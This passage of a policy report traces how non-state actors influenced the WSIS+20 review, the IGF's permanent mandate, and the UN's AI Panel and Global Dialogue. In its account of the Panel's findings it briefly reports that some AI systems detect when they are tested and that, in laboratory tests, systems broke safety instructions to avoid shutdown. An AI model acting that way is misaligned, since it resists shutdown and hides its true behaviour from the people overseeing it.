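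Both arguments are reasonable, and the group did not finish on time. In its 2012 report, it recommended that each IGF consider specific policy questions and publish "messages" setting out where participants agreed and disagreed. Organisers can write these without asking anyone to sign them. The messages made the discussions easier for outsiders to use, but ministries could still ignore them without explaining why.

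### The agreed text at NETmundial

In April 2014 Brazil hosted NETmundial, a two-day meeting in São Paulo outside the UN. Its participants did agree on a text. President Dilma Rousseff had taken up internet governance after the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, including of her own communications. Organisers collected 188 written proposals, published a draft and received more than a thousand comments on it. At the meeting, governments, companies, civil society and the technical and academic community each had a microphone and took turns speaking. Mixed committees then finished the text.

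The resulting statement set out principles and a "roadmap" for internet governance. No government could block it, partly because it was not binding. Russia and Cuba objected and India withheld its endorsement, but the organisers went ahead.

Campaigners had equal access to the microphones but did not get what they most wanted. The statement left net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, for later discussion, and many civil society groups thought its language on surveillance was too weak. Participants welcomed the US government's plan to give up authority over the root zone file, which took effect in 2016, but the government had announced that plan a month before they met.

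NETmundial's participants also asked for the IGF to have stable funding and a mandate longer than five years. Within twenty months, at its December 2015 review of the information summit, the General Assembly renewed the forum for ten years instead of five but left its funding voluntary. NETmundial may have helped, though governments negotiated the 2015 resolution themselves and many of them supported renewal anyway.

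### From the elements paper to a broken silence

The ten-year mandate ran out in 2025, when the General Assembly held its next review, WSIS+20. On 20 June the co-facilitators, Ekitela Lokaale of Kenya and Suela Janina of Albania, published an "elements paper", a short outline of subjects for the zero draft. According to *The WSIS+20 Elements Paper Has Been Released* (Rosas, 2025), a message to Internet Society members, the outline did not indicate what they intended for the IGF's mandate.

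Governments and other groups sent comments during July, and the zero draft followed on 29 August. The draft drew more than 100 written comments from all sides, according to CircleID's *WSIS+20*, a detailed account sympathetic to the IGF. The co-facilitators issued a first revision on 7 November and a second on 3 December.

Up to this point, anyone could read the drafts and respond to them. Governments then met at UN headquarters from 9 December, with no outsiders present. CircleID reports that most of them had seemed fairly satisfied with the second revision, but two days of line-by-line negotiation left most of its paragraphs in brackets. The co-facilitators sent out a third revision under the silence procedure. On 12 December, a handful of governments objected to 55 of the 127 paragraphs, and the United States said it could not support the document.

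A fourth revision, dated 13 December, also met opposition. The President of the General Assembly worked out a final version overnight and presented it on the morning of 16 December, as the high-level meeting opened. Governments adopted it the next day without a vote, as resolution 80/173. Several immediately listed the parts they rejected. The United States distanced itself from references to gender, climate and the Sustainable Development Goals, while the Group of 77 and China thought the whole package was too weak.

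### A sounding board outside the room

The review gave non-state actors one new channel, the Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board. The EU had proposed such a body to help the co-facilitators gather views and expertise, according to *EU non-papers on the 20-year review of the World Summit*, a page from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The board's members came from different regions and kinds of organisation and served from July to December, according to the internet registry DotAsia (2025). Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, sat on it as chair of the IGF's Leadership Panel.

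The board held consultations, published statements and offered "office hours" to anyone who wanted to talk. But it could not even observe the negotiations, and CircleID says that few governments joined the consultations with non-state groups. In its last consultation, on 8 December, the board invited comments on particular paragraphs of the second revision. Governments began negotiating that text the next morning, so anyone with an amendment had less than a day to find a delegation to sponsor it.

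Global Partners Digital, a civil society group that took part in the review, says in *WSIS+20* (2025) that the board contributed to better-informed exchanges between groups, but that any future board would need clearer selection criteria and more transparency and accountability. There is no good evidence that any sentence entered the resolution because of the board.

### Two passages through six versions

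The drafts make it possible to follow the decision on the IGF and a passage on government surveillance from the zero draft to adoption.

| Version | IGF's status and funding | Surveillance by states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero draft, 29 August | Permanent, with the Secretary-General to make proposals on funding | Must be legal, necessary and proportionate, with remedies for victims |
| Revision 1, 7 November | No change | Passage deleted |
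| Revision 2, 3 December | Adds a secretariat in the UN's economic and social department and "a mix of core UN funding and voluntary contributions" | Still absent |
| Revision 3, 11 December | No change | Limits and remedies return |
| Revision 4, 13 December | Funding mix deleted | No change |
| Adopted text, 17 December | No change | No change |

### What the zero draft already contained

The decision to make the IGF "a permanent forum of the United Nations" appears in the ITU's copy of the co-facilitators' *Zero Draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* (2025), and it stayed in every revision. Many non-state actors had asked for it. Eighteen organisations, including Access Now, Article 19 and APC, did so in the Global Digital Rights Coalition for WSIS's *Joint Input to Elements Paper for the WSIS+20 overall review* (2025). The Internet Architecture Board, a group of senior engineers, also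 asked for a permanent mandate, according to CADE's *IAB submits input to the WSIS+20 Elements Paper*.

But governments also wanted a permanent forum. The EU had requested one on 24 July, five weeks before the zero draft, and CADE's *G77 and China outline priorities for WSIS+20 review* reports that the Group of 77 and China supported one too. That made the proposal an easy choice for the co-facilitators, and CircleID reports that nobody challenged it in the final negotiations. The proposal's match with civil society's request is therefore weak evidence that civil society influenced it.

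The evidence for influence is a little stronger on human rights. The elements paper mentioned surveillance only as a concern. In July the coalition asked governments to say that states should refrain from internet shutdowns, online censorship and unlawful or arbitrary surveillance. The zero draft then told states to avoid "undue restrictions" and gave the same three examples. It also had a separate paragraph limiting the use of targeted surveillance technology.

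The co-facilitators may have taken this from the coalition's paper, which arrived at the right moment, or directly from the earlier General Assembly resolutions that the coalition had listed beside each proposal. According to Barbotte's *EU input to the WSIS+20 Zero Draft*, the EU had also sent in a paper on human rights. Without a record of how the co-facilitators wrote the paragraphs, it is impossible to choose between these explanations.

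Some of the coalition's requests did not appear in any draft. One was that governments stop using new technologies that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". The coalition cited a 2024 General Assembly resolution for this language, which should have made it easier to accept. After the review, Global Partners Digital, a member of the coalition, regretted the omission.

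### What governments added later

The zero draft changed substantially before the closed talks began. In the first revision, the United Nations' *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), the co-facilitators deleted the paragraph on surveillance technology and replaced the list of undue restrictions with a shorter promise to refrain from "Internet shutdowns and measures that target Internet access". Digital Watch's *Revision 1 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released* (2025) traces that phrase to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy from September 2024, so governments had already accepted it once. The revision was firmer on shutdowns because it no longer left room for "due" ones, but it did not mention censorship or surveillance.

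In the same revision, the co-facilitators added a sentence in which governments "take note" of guidelines on how to run consultations that include non-state actors. A follow-up meeting to NETmundial had produced the guidelines in April 2024, but the zero draft did not mention them. The coalition had wanted the resolution to base participation on the guidelines, whereas "take note" is one of the weakest verbs in UN drafting. The sentence stayed in the final text. The coalition plausibly influenced this addition, but the EU had also pointed to the guidelines when it proposed the sounding board.

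The second revision (United Nations, 2025) added the funding language. It kept the IGF's secretariat in the Department of Economic and Social Affairs and asked the Secretary-General for a plan combining core UN money with donations. The coalition had asked for "adequate and dedicated funding", but the EU's request was a much closer match because it named both the department and the combination of regular UN budget and voluntary contributions. Lobbying by a bloc of governments is the best explanation for this change, though non-state groups wanted a similar result.

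### What changed in the closed talks

The third revision, dated 11 December, restored the safeguards on surveillance (United Nations, 2025). It called on states to use surveillance technologies only in line with human rights law, "including the principles of legality, necessity and proportionality", and to provide remedies. The new paragraph was no longer limited to "targeted" surveillance, but it expressed "concern" where the zero draft had expressed "deep concern".

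This is the most interesting change in the review for studying non-state influence, because campaigners had wanted such limits since July and the paragraph returned after the co-facilitators had dropped it. Campaigners had a chance to ask for it again on 8 December, but a delegation in the closed talks had to propose or accept it, and accounts of the talks do not name that delegation. Governments also had an obvious source of their own, since the final paragraphs on privacy and surveillance, according to CircleID, repeat language from the 2015 review and the Global Digital Compact. To establish influence, a researcher would need the comments from 8 December and the amendment that a delegation tabled afterwards.

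Other human rights wording disappeared from the same revision. In the second revision, governments had listed six human rights treaties, including those on civil and political rights, women and children. The third named the Universal Declaration and then referred only to "other relevant human rights treaties". The co-facilitators also removed "human rights defenders" from a sentence on protecting journalists and civil society.

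The wording on the UN's human rights office also became weaker during the negotiations. The coalition had wanted the office to help lead the follow-up on human rights and ethics. The zero draft covered more themes, calling on the office to play a part in all of the follow-up, and the third revision still contained a request that it contribute. In the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), governments merely "recall" that the office "continues to contribute". CircleID nevertheless considers the recognition of the office a step forward. It also notes that Russia was unhappy with the office's role, which may explain the softer verb.

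Governments dropped the promise of a funding mix after ten days. It was still in the third revision, but the fourth (United Nations, 2025) includes only a request for a proposal "to ensure sustainable funding". Governments kept a reference to UN budgetary procedures, so the Secretary-General could still propose core funding, but they removed the only wording that specifically requested it. It is unclear from accounts of the talks who objected. The final text gave the Secretary-General until September 2026 to submit the proposal.

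One late change favoured the IGF's supporters. The first three revisions called the forum "a unique platform" or "a unique and global platform" for discussion. The fourth called it "the primary multistakeholder platform", as the EU had requested in July and as governments had already agreed in the Global Digital Compact.

The old argument over recommendations returned in these talks. Some governments wanted a separate track at the IGF, which according to CircleID they wanted to negotiate recommendations. Others feared that this would turn the forum into an intergovernmental body. In the third revision, the IGF was to consider a "segment" for dialogue between governments and other groups. Two days later, this had become a segment for dialogue "amongst governments", open to everyone else. In the final text, governments dropped "segment" and asked the IGF to work on "a dialogue among Governments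 with the participation of all stakeholders".

CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* points out that the IGF already has dedicated sessions for groups such as parliamentarians, so the change may prove minor. But the forum is meant for everyone, and governments redesigned part of it in negotiations that excluded all other participants.

### How much credit participants deserve

Organisations that took part were mostly pleased. In *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*, written for the Internet Society, Rosas (2025) called the permanent mandate a "significant victory" and said the society's efforts had succeeded. APC welcomed the mandate for bringing long-term stability. Afnic said non-governmental contributions, including its own, had "greatly enriched" the process. All three had campaigned for years to keep the IGF, but none explains why governments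 would otherwise have let it lapse.

CircleID argues that the multistakeholder approach has grown stronger because UN texts use "multistakeholder" or "stakeholders" more often. It counted 22 uses in the 122 paragraphs of the Tunis Agenda, 19 in the 71 paragraphs of the 2015 resolution and 51 in the 127 paragraphs of the 2025 one, a rise from about 1.8 to 4 for every ten paragraphs. Like the count of references to women in Agenda 21, this is not evidence of influence, since governments used the words most often in 2025, the year they kept non-state actors out of the final negotiations.

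Governments supported the IGF so broadly that it would probably have continued without a campaign in 2025. Making it permanent also committed them to little, because the forum could not make decisions and they had not agreed to pay for it. The earlier work of non-state actors probably mattered more. For two decades they had supplied most of the forum's speakers, organised its local versions and given governments a working institution to renew. Comparing the drafts of 2025 can't measure that contribution.

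Companies may have had a more direct effect at the end. After the third revision, the United States indicated it would probably call for a vote. CircleID reports that leading American technology organisations then wrote to the State Department, urging it to keep supporting the IGF and the multistakeholder approach. On 17 December the United States spoke last, listed its objections and said it would not ask for a vote.

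The letter may not have been decisive, since the text had changed in the meantime and the United States would probably have lost a vote. If it did help, the companies influenced whether governments reached consensus, and they did so by lobbying their own government rather than through the sounding board or the written consultations.

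## The UN's AI Panel and AI Dialogue, from proposal to first year, 2023–2026

The General Assembly created two bodies for artificial intelligence four months before it made the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) permanent. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews research for governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments and non-state actors. Neither can make rules, but the Panel's members write its reports without government editing. Few non-state actors in the earlier cases had that much control over an official UN text.

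### From an advisory group to the Global Digital Compact

In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 39 people to a High-level Advisory Body on AI. They included government officials, academics, campaigners and staff of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All served in a personal capacity, as WGIG's members had. James Manyika of Google co-chaired the group with Carme Artigas, then in charge of digital policy in the Spanish government.

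In an interim report that December, the group proposed that the UN should regularly assess where AI was heading, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out on 19 September 2024. The group asked for an independent scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, and a global fund to help poorer countries develop and use AI.

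Three days later governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they committed to creating both the panel and the dialogue. They had been negotiating it since the spring, so the final report came too late to have given them the idea. The interim report came early enough, but diplomats already knew the climate panel well and could have copied it without reading the advisory group's work. The group may also have fitted its final recommendations to the nearly finished Compact.

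The evidence of influence is better for the fund. In the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General for options for voluntary financing of AI training and infrastructure, taking into account the advisory group's recommendations on a fund. Delegations rarely name the source of an idea so openly. However, governments asked only for options and did not create the fund. As in earlier negotiations, they were more willing to accept new discussions than new spending. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) still described the fund as a proposal by the Secretary-General.

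### What resolution 79/325 settled

The Compact left the details of both bodies to later negotiations, which ambassadors from Costa Rica and Spain led in 2025. The General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the UN's page for the next Dialogue. Governments kept the advisory group's idea of an annual scientific report by experts serving in a personal capacity, but cut its proposed dialogue from two meetings a year to one.

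The Secretary-General issues an open call for Panel members, considers governments' nominations and recommends 40 people. The General Assembly then appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. UN employees cannot serve, and members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

Disclosing conflicts of interest is a weaker safeguard than excluding people who have them. Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce joined the Panel while working for companies that sell the technology it assesses. Excluding people like them would also have had a drawback, because companies know things about their own systems that outside scientists can't observe.

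The final rules do not show who asked for them. Campaigners worried about corporate capture could have wanted the limit on affiliations, while small states had their own reasons to stop Americans and Chinese from filling the Panel. The UN describes the talks as intergovernmental negotiations with "broad consultations with diverse stakeholders", and it links to the earlier revisions of the resolution. The consultations are evidence that stakeholders had access, but not that they influenced the rules.

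The resolution also requires the Panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel can report, for example, that companies design most safety tests for their own models, but it isn't supposed to tell governments to require outside testing. Governments limited both the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain, so neither can deal with autonomous weapons.

### The vote on the members

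More than 2,600 people were candidates for the Panel's 40 places, according to a UN notice (2026). In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's choices by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. An American diplomat told the Assembly that the Panel went beyond the UN's mandate and that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

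Six months earlier, no government had asked for a vote on the resolution that created the Panel. Despite the US objection, the Panel includes two scientists from the United States, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. China also has two members, Haitao Song and Jian Wang.

The Secretary-General chose WGIG's members without needing the Assembly's approval, so governments have more control over who sits on the AI Panel than they had over WGIG's membership. They have less control over the contents of the AI Panel's reports than they do at the climate panel, where government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

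### How the Panel wrote its preliminary report

The Panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. In between, it held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The members elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

Three people from the UN University helped the Panel with drafting and editing, and officials from UN bodies such as UNESCO, the ITU and the human rights office served as rapporteurs. The Panel states that it had full discretion over the content and that the drafting staff answered to it on substance. Like the IGF, the Panel relied on donors in its first year. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, contributed money or help in kind.

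Groups outside the Panel had little time to influence the report. The Panel calls it a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests that these groups will have their main opportunity before the next report.

The Panel borrows the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of experts that Bengio also chairs. The dilemma is that governments can act on AI before they have good evidence, or wait for the evidence and find that it is too late. The Panel cites the safety report for this and several other points. Because Bengio led both projects, the idea could easily reach the Panel without needing a government to sponsor it.

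### What the Panel found

The Panel's first finding is that AI systems are improving faster than anyone can measure or govern them. The Panel cites scores on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

| Benchmark | Earlier top score | Top score by spring 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions written to be hard for AI) | 8% | 45%, after 16 months |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 36% in 2023 | About 95% |
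| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 19% in January 2025 | 88% |

Such tests are becoming less informative. The answers may have been in the models' training data, and some models can detect when they are being tested. The Panel also warns that governments mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so confidence in a system's safety depends largely on the developer's goodwill.

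It finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, will follow their instructions, and it finds growing evidence that some already don't. In laboratory tests, systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

Much of the report concerns inequality between countries. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, and China had 15%. Private companies produced 91% of that year's notable models. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI.

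Unequal treatment of languages can also be dangerous. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary company codes, and found that few have any measure of whether they work. In places the Panel comes close to breaching the limit on giving advice. It describes regulating the design of persuasive systems, and not only their output, as "the most urgent governance shift required", and calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". A government that already thinks the UN is overreaching could object to both statements.

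### How it handled disagreement

The mandate requires the Panel to document disagreements as well as consensus. The members state that the report reflects their "broad consensus" and that individual members may not endorse every point. This disclaimer helped 40 people finish in three months, but readers cannot tell from it who disagreed or about what.

Disagreement in the research is easier to see. On jobs, the Panel cites an American study that found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and contrasts it with Danish data showing almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the results may also differ because young workers in exposed jobs are more vulnerable than a wider group. In its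 section on evidence gaps, the Panel is more careful and concludes that research does not yet show clearly how AI affects the labour market.

The same section lists other questions without confident answers, including whether gains on individual tasks will raise productivity across the economy, how far AI helps non-state groups make biological weapons, and whether governance instruments work.

The Panel left these questions for later work. It plans shorter "thematic briefs" on subjects such as child safety and the environment, and the first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a UN press release (2026).

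### What the consultations could change

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue. According to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the choice of two smaller countries reflected an effort to move away from the Western nations that usually dominate such forums. López and Tammsaar consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions, more than twice as many as the UN had for the Rio+20 zero draft. The submissions came from governments, companies, civil society and individuals in every UN regional group, according to the UN notice.

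The submissions could do little to change the subjects on the agenda because governments had already listed seven topics in resolution 79/325. The co-chairs grouped these topics under four proposed themes: AI's opportunities and wider effects, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights. The UN listed beside each theme the clauses it came from. The four proposed themes became the final programme.

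In January, New York University's Center on International Cooperation published detailed advice on the purpose of the Dialogue. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommended that the first two Dialogues produce specific outcomes, including a paper on options for making the many existing AI institutions work together. It warned that the first meeting should not become "two days of scripted national statements".

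### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports the attendance figures released with the summary: more than 3,000 people, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants, and an academic blog cites the same number from a UN web page. The larger figure may include people who registered but did not come.

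The programme gave non-state actors a formal role, though a smaller one than governments had. On the first morning, after the Panel had presented its findings, governments had a two-hour plenary, followed by a one-hour mixed session, according to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. That afternoon, the discussions on AI's opportunities and on the gap between countries ran at the same time, so an organisation with one representative could attend only one of them.

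Governments and other participants could speak in the thematic discussions if they had signed up in advance. The organisers told them their remarks would help identify ideas "for consideration in the Co-Chairs' summary", according to the UN transcript of the first discussion.

Non-state actors could also apply to co-chair a thematic discussion alongside a minister or other senior official. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and campaign groups, co-chaired the discussion on safety. She later argued in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) that the means of dealing with AI's risks already exist. Co-chairing gave non-state actors more responsibility than they had in the morning hearings on the Sustainable Development Goals, but the sessions involved no negotiation.

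### What governments wanted

The written statements differed most clearly on human rights. *Dialogue as Governance*, by three legal scholars (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), reports that the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI "grounded in international human rights law". The statement of the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Neither did those of Japan, Türkiye and a group of countries, led by China and Zambia, that promotes international cooperation on AI training and infrastructure.

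A large bloc often omits subjects its members can't agree on, so leaving one out doesn't necessarily mean the bloc opposes it. Uruguay, a member of the Group of 77, raised human rights on its own. Still, a campaigner could have told from these statements which governments to ask first to sponsor a sentence on rights.

Access to AI technology and the ability to govern its use came up repeatedly. The three scholars think the Dialogue could most realistically produce commitments on these issues, because they fit the UN's work on development. They found much less in the statements about where governments should deal with AI's risks to peace and security.

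Before the meeting, in September 2025, a White House official had told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. The following February, the United States voted against appointing the Panel's members. China supports a UN role, but Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes Chinese ambitions to build an alternative set of institutions for governing AI. The two countries with the most computing power therefore had different reasons not to rely on the Dialogue.

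### What non-state participants thought of it

On 31 July, five civil society coalitions published a joint assessment, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They called the meeting an important start and praised the co-chairs, but complained that they had few chances to engage directly with governments. They also thought women and Indigenous Peoples had too small a role and that human rights had received uneven attention across the four themes.

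Some of the coalitions' complaints were practical. They asked the organisers to tell speakers when they were on the list, to stop changing panels in the last two weeks, and to help people from developing countries get visas. These requests suggest that some participants had trouble using the access they formally had. The coalitions also offered praise, but this does not make their criticism less credible, because people who had just spent time and money on the trip had reason to want a better second meeting.

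The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) takes a more favourable view. It concludes that the first cycle set up a process for every country and tested its format. It also notes that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes substantive agreement harder, a problem that better organisation won't solve.

### Three requests and the co-chairs' summary

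López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. They observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN's digital office reproduces in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI holds promise for development if its opportunities are weighed against its risks and countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Closing the gaps between countries in infrastructure, skills and data takes sustained investment and cooperation.
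- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

The five coalitions had made specific requests for this summary more than five weeks before it came out. The table compares three of those requests with the closest passage in the four convergences.

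| Request | Nearest passage |
| --- | --- |
| A "precautionary approach" as the baseline for developing and using AI | Opportunities are "weighed against" risks |
| Bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and harmful social scoring | Human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle" |
| Reaffirm the mandate of the UN human rights office | The UN "offers a distinctive convening platform", with no mention of the office |

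None of the three requests is on the co-chairs' list of areas of convergence. The co-chairs present the list as their own observations and do not attribute any of it to a government or organisation. The list is a small part of the 18-page summary, so a request could still appear elsewhere as a point that some participants raised, without any suggestion that others agreed with it.

The request for bans faced particular difficulties. The coalitions pointed out that the General Assembly had used similar language in a 2024 resolution on AI, but campaigners had cited the same resolution in the WSIS+20 review, also without success. The coalitions' examples included AI systems "that enable lethal force", which were largely outside the Dialogue's scope because governments had excluded military uses.

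The coalitions also wanted the co-chairs to acknowledge that international human rights law "already applies" to the design, sale and use of AI, but the co-chairs wrote that human rights must be considered. The difference matters because a company or ministry can consider a right and then decide against it, whereas it must comply with a legal duty.

The coalitions came closer to what they wanted on children. They had asked for particular attention to AI's effects on children, especially in education, and harm to children is the only specific harm in the four convergences. The Center on International Cooperation also found that child protection stood out among the summary's recurring themes. But few governments would object to protecting children, and the Panel had warned about AI-generated abuse material only days before the meeting. The match is therefore weak evidence that the coalitions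 influenced the co-chairs.

The evidence that the Panel influenced the summary is stronger. A heading in the Panel's report says the AI divide is "not just about access, but about capacity to influence" how AI develops. The first point of convergence in the co-chairs' summary is a call to build "capacity, not access alone". The Panel had presented its findings to the co-chairs on the opening morning, so they could have taken the idea from that presentation.

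There are other explanations. Governments had listed capacity gaps as a topic in resolution 79/325, and many submissions probably made the same distinction. The UN's digital office also coordinates the Panel's secretariat and helps run the Dialogue's, so its officials could have carried the phrase from one document to the other. The four convergences do not include anything like the Panel's warning that nobody has reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. Governments would find that warning harder to act on.

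### Why a summary differs from an adopted text

Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the Dialogue is a discussion forum without binding results. Governments do not negotiate or adopt the co-chairs' summary. A delegation that dislikes a sentence can complain to the co-chairs, but it cannot put the sentence in brackets or block the document. A non-state actor therefore needs to persuade only the two co-chairing ambassadors and their staff, and does not need a government to sponsor its proposal.

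The co-chairs could describe human rights as an area of convergence, even though the Group of 77 and China had not mentioned them, because no member of the bloc had to accept the wording. For the same reason, the wording carries less weight in a later negotiation, where those governments can truthfully say they never agreed to it. If they had adopted it in a resolution, other states could quote it to them, as delegates did with the Global Digital Compact in the WSIS+20 talks.

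Governments can leave suggestions from a dialogue out of the decision that follows. In the summary of the 1999 tourism dialogue, the chair suggested work on indigenous peoples' rights to land and water, but governments did not include it in the decision they adopted nine days after the dialogue ended.

The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The four convergences leave open what the UN should deal with, in what order and through which bodies.

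### Preparing for New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea. By mid-November the Panel had begun publishing its thematic briefs.

Williams and Cha have a harder task than López and Tammsaar had. Besides running the meeting, they must hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI internationally, to contribute to the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. For the first time since they adopted resolution 79/325, governments will have to agree on wording about the Dialogue's subject matter.

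The five coalitions have asked the new co-chairs to keep holding online and regional consultations and to attend the next IGF, where the co-chairs could test their priorities with people outside government. Both steps would give non-state actors a chance to comment before May. But the mandate describes the consultations on common understandings as "intergovernmental", so non-state actors are not guaranteed a part in them.

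## How the AI Panel and Dialogue could affect a negotiated text

Neither the AI Panel nor the AI Dialogue can adopt rules, so their work affects a negotiated text only if governments use it in the negotiation. As of early December 2026, governments might do so in six sets of talks.

| Text or talks | Who writes | Timing | Who else may comment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common understandings on AI priorities | The second Dialogue's co-chairs, with governments | Dialogue on 3–4 May 2027 | Anyone the co-chairs choose to consult |
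| Review of the Global Digital Compact | Two co-facilitators | September 2027 | "All stakeholders", under rules that governments negotiate first |
| Guterres's framework on AI risks | No drafter named | Within a year of 23 November 2026 | Undecided |
| Manchester Compact | Britain, as G20 president | Summit in November 2027 | Groups that Britain invites |
| Paris Call | Already finished, on France's initiative | Signed on 9 November 2026 | Companies signed alongside governments |
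| US–China talks | The two governments | Continuing | No announced role for others |

### The two UN texts due in 2027

The first two texts are linked because the common understandings are meant to feed into the Compact review. The Center on International Cooperation dates that review to September 2027, while Brookings places it in May, alongside the Dialogue. But according to the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13*, governments scheduled it for the General Assembly's 82nd session, which doesn't open until September.

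The Panel has to present its findings at every Dialogue. In 2026 it published its report five days before the Geneva meeting. If the 2027 report comes out as close to the meeting, governments may have settled much of the common understandings before they can read it. The thematic briefs the Panel publishes between reports would then be more useful to negotiators.

For the Compact review, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-facilitators, who first lead consultations on the modalities. Governments have promised "meaningful participation of all stakeholders", but this does not specify whether outsiders may see each draft or attend the negotiations. In the WSIS+20 review, the co-facilitators published an elements paper six months before adoption and a zero draft about three and a half months before. On a similar timetable, an elements paper for the Compact review would appear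 in March 2027 and a zero draft in June. Anyone who wants the zero draft to include one of the Panel's findings would have to approach the co-facilitators by the spring.

The scope of the review matters as much as the timetable. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argues that a narrow review would assess only the Compact's own paragraphs, while a broad one could assess all the separate arrangements for governing AI together. Schoemaker works for the UN University and so has a professional interest in a larger UN role, but the point about scope is sound. Governments have already created the two AI bodies they promised in the Compact, and a narrow review could record this without discussing what the Panel found. Supporters of a broad review can cite the WSIS+20 outcome. IISD reports that governments used it to encourage the 2027 meeting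 to consider how well the Compact fits with the WSIS commitments.

Some subjects will attract sponsors more easily than others. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before Geneva, while most other groups put safety first. The Group of 77 and China could sponsor a proposal on skills or computing power. Uruguay, speaking for the bloc in July, said the next divide would increasingly concern "access to the capacity to shape technology", which is close to the Panel's finding on the AI divide. The EU is a likelier sponsor for a proposal based on the Panel's safety findings, because its statement in Geneva stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline.

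### A framework without a drafter

Guterres made a more ambitious request at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop a framework within a year and to set up credible, independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that governments should use the Panel and the Dialogue to cooperate on AI risks, including by developing common methods for evaluating them (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

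These talks would draw on the Panel more directly than the other five sets would. The Panel has already reported that tests of AI systems are becoming less informative. These talks are also the least certain to produce a text. A Secretary-General can propose a negotiation, but governments have to open it, normally through a General Assembly resolution. Barbados could sponsor such a resolution. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants in the summit had urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control.

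Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to take up the request. Governments could save time by adding the framework to the Compact review, which will have co-facilitators and a date anyway. But a government that wanted to keep the review narrow would then have another reason to resist.

### Manchester, Paris and the two largest AI powers

Britain's proposal has both a drafter and a deadline. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

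- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
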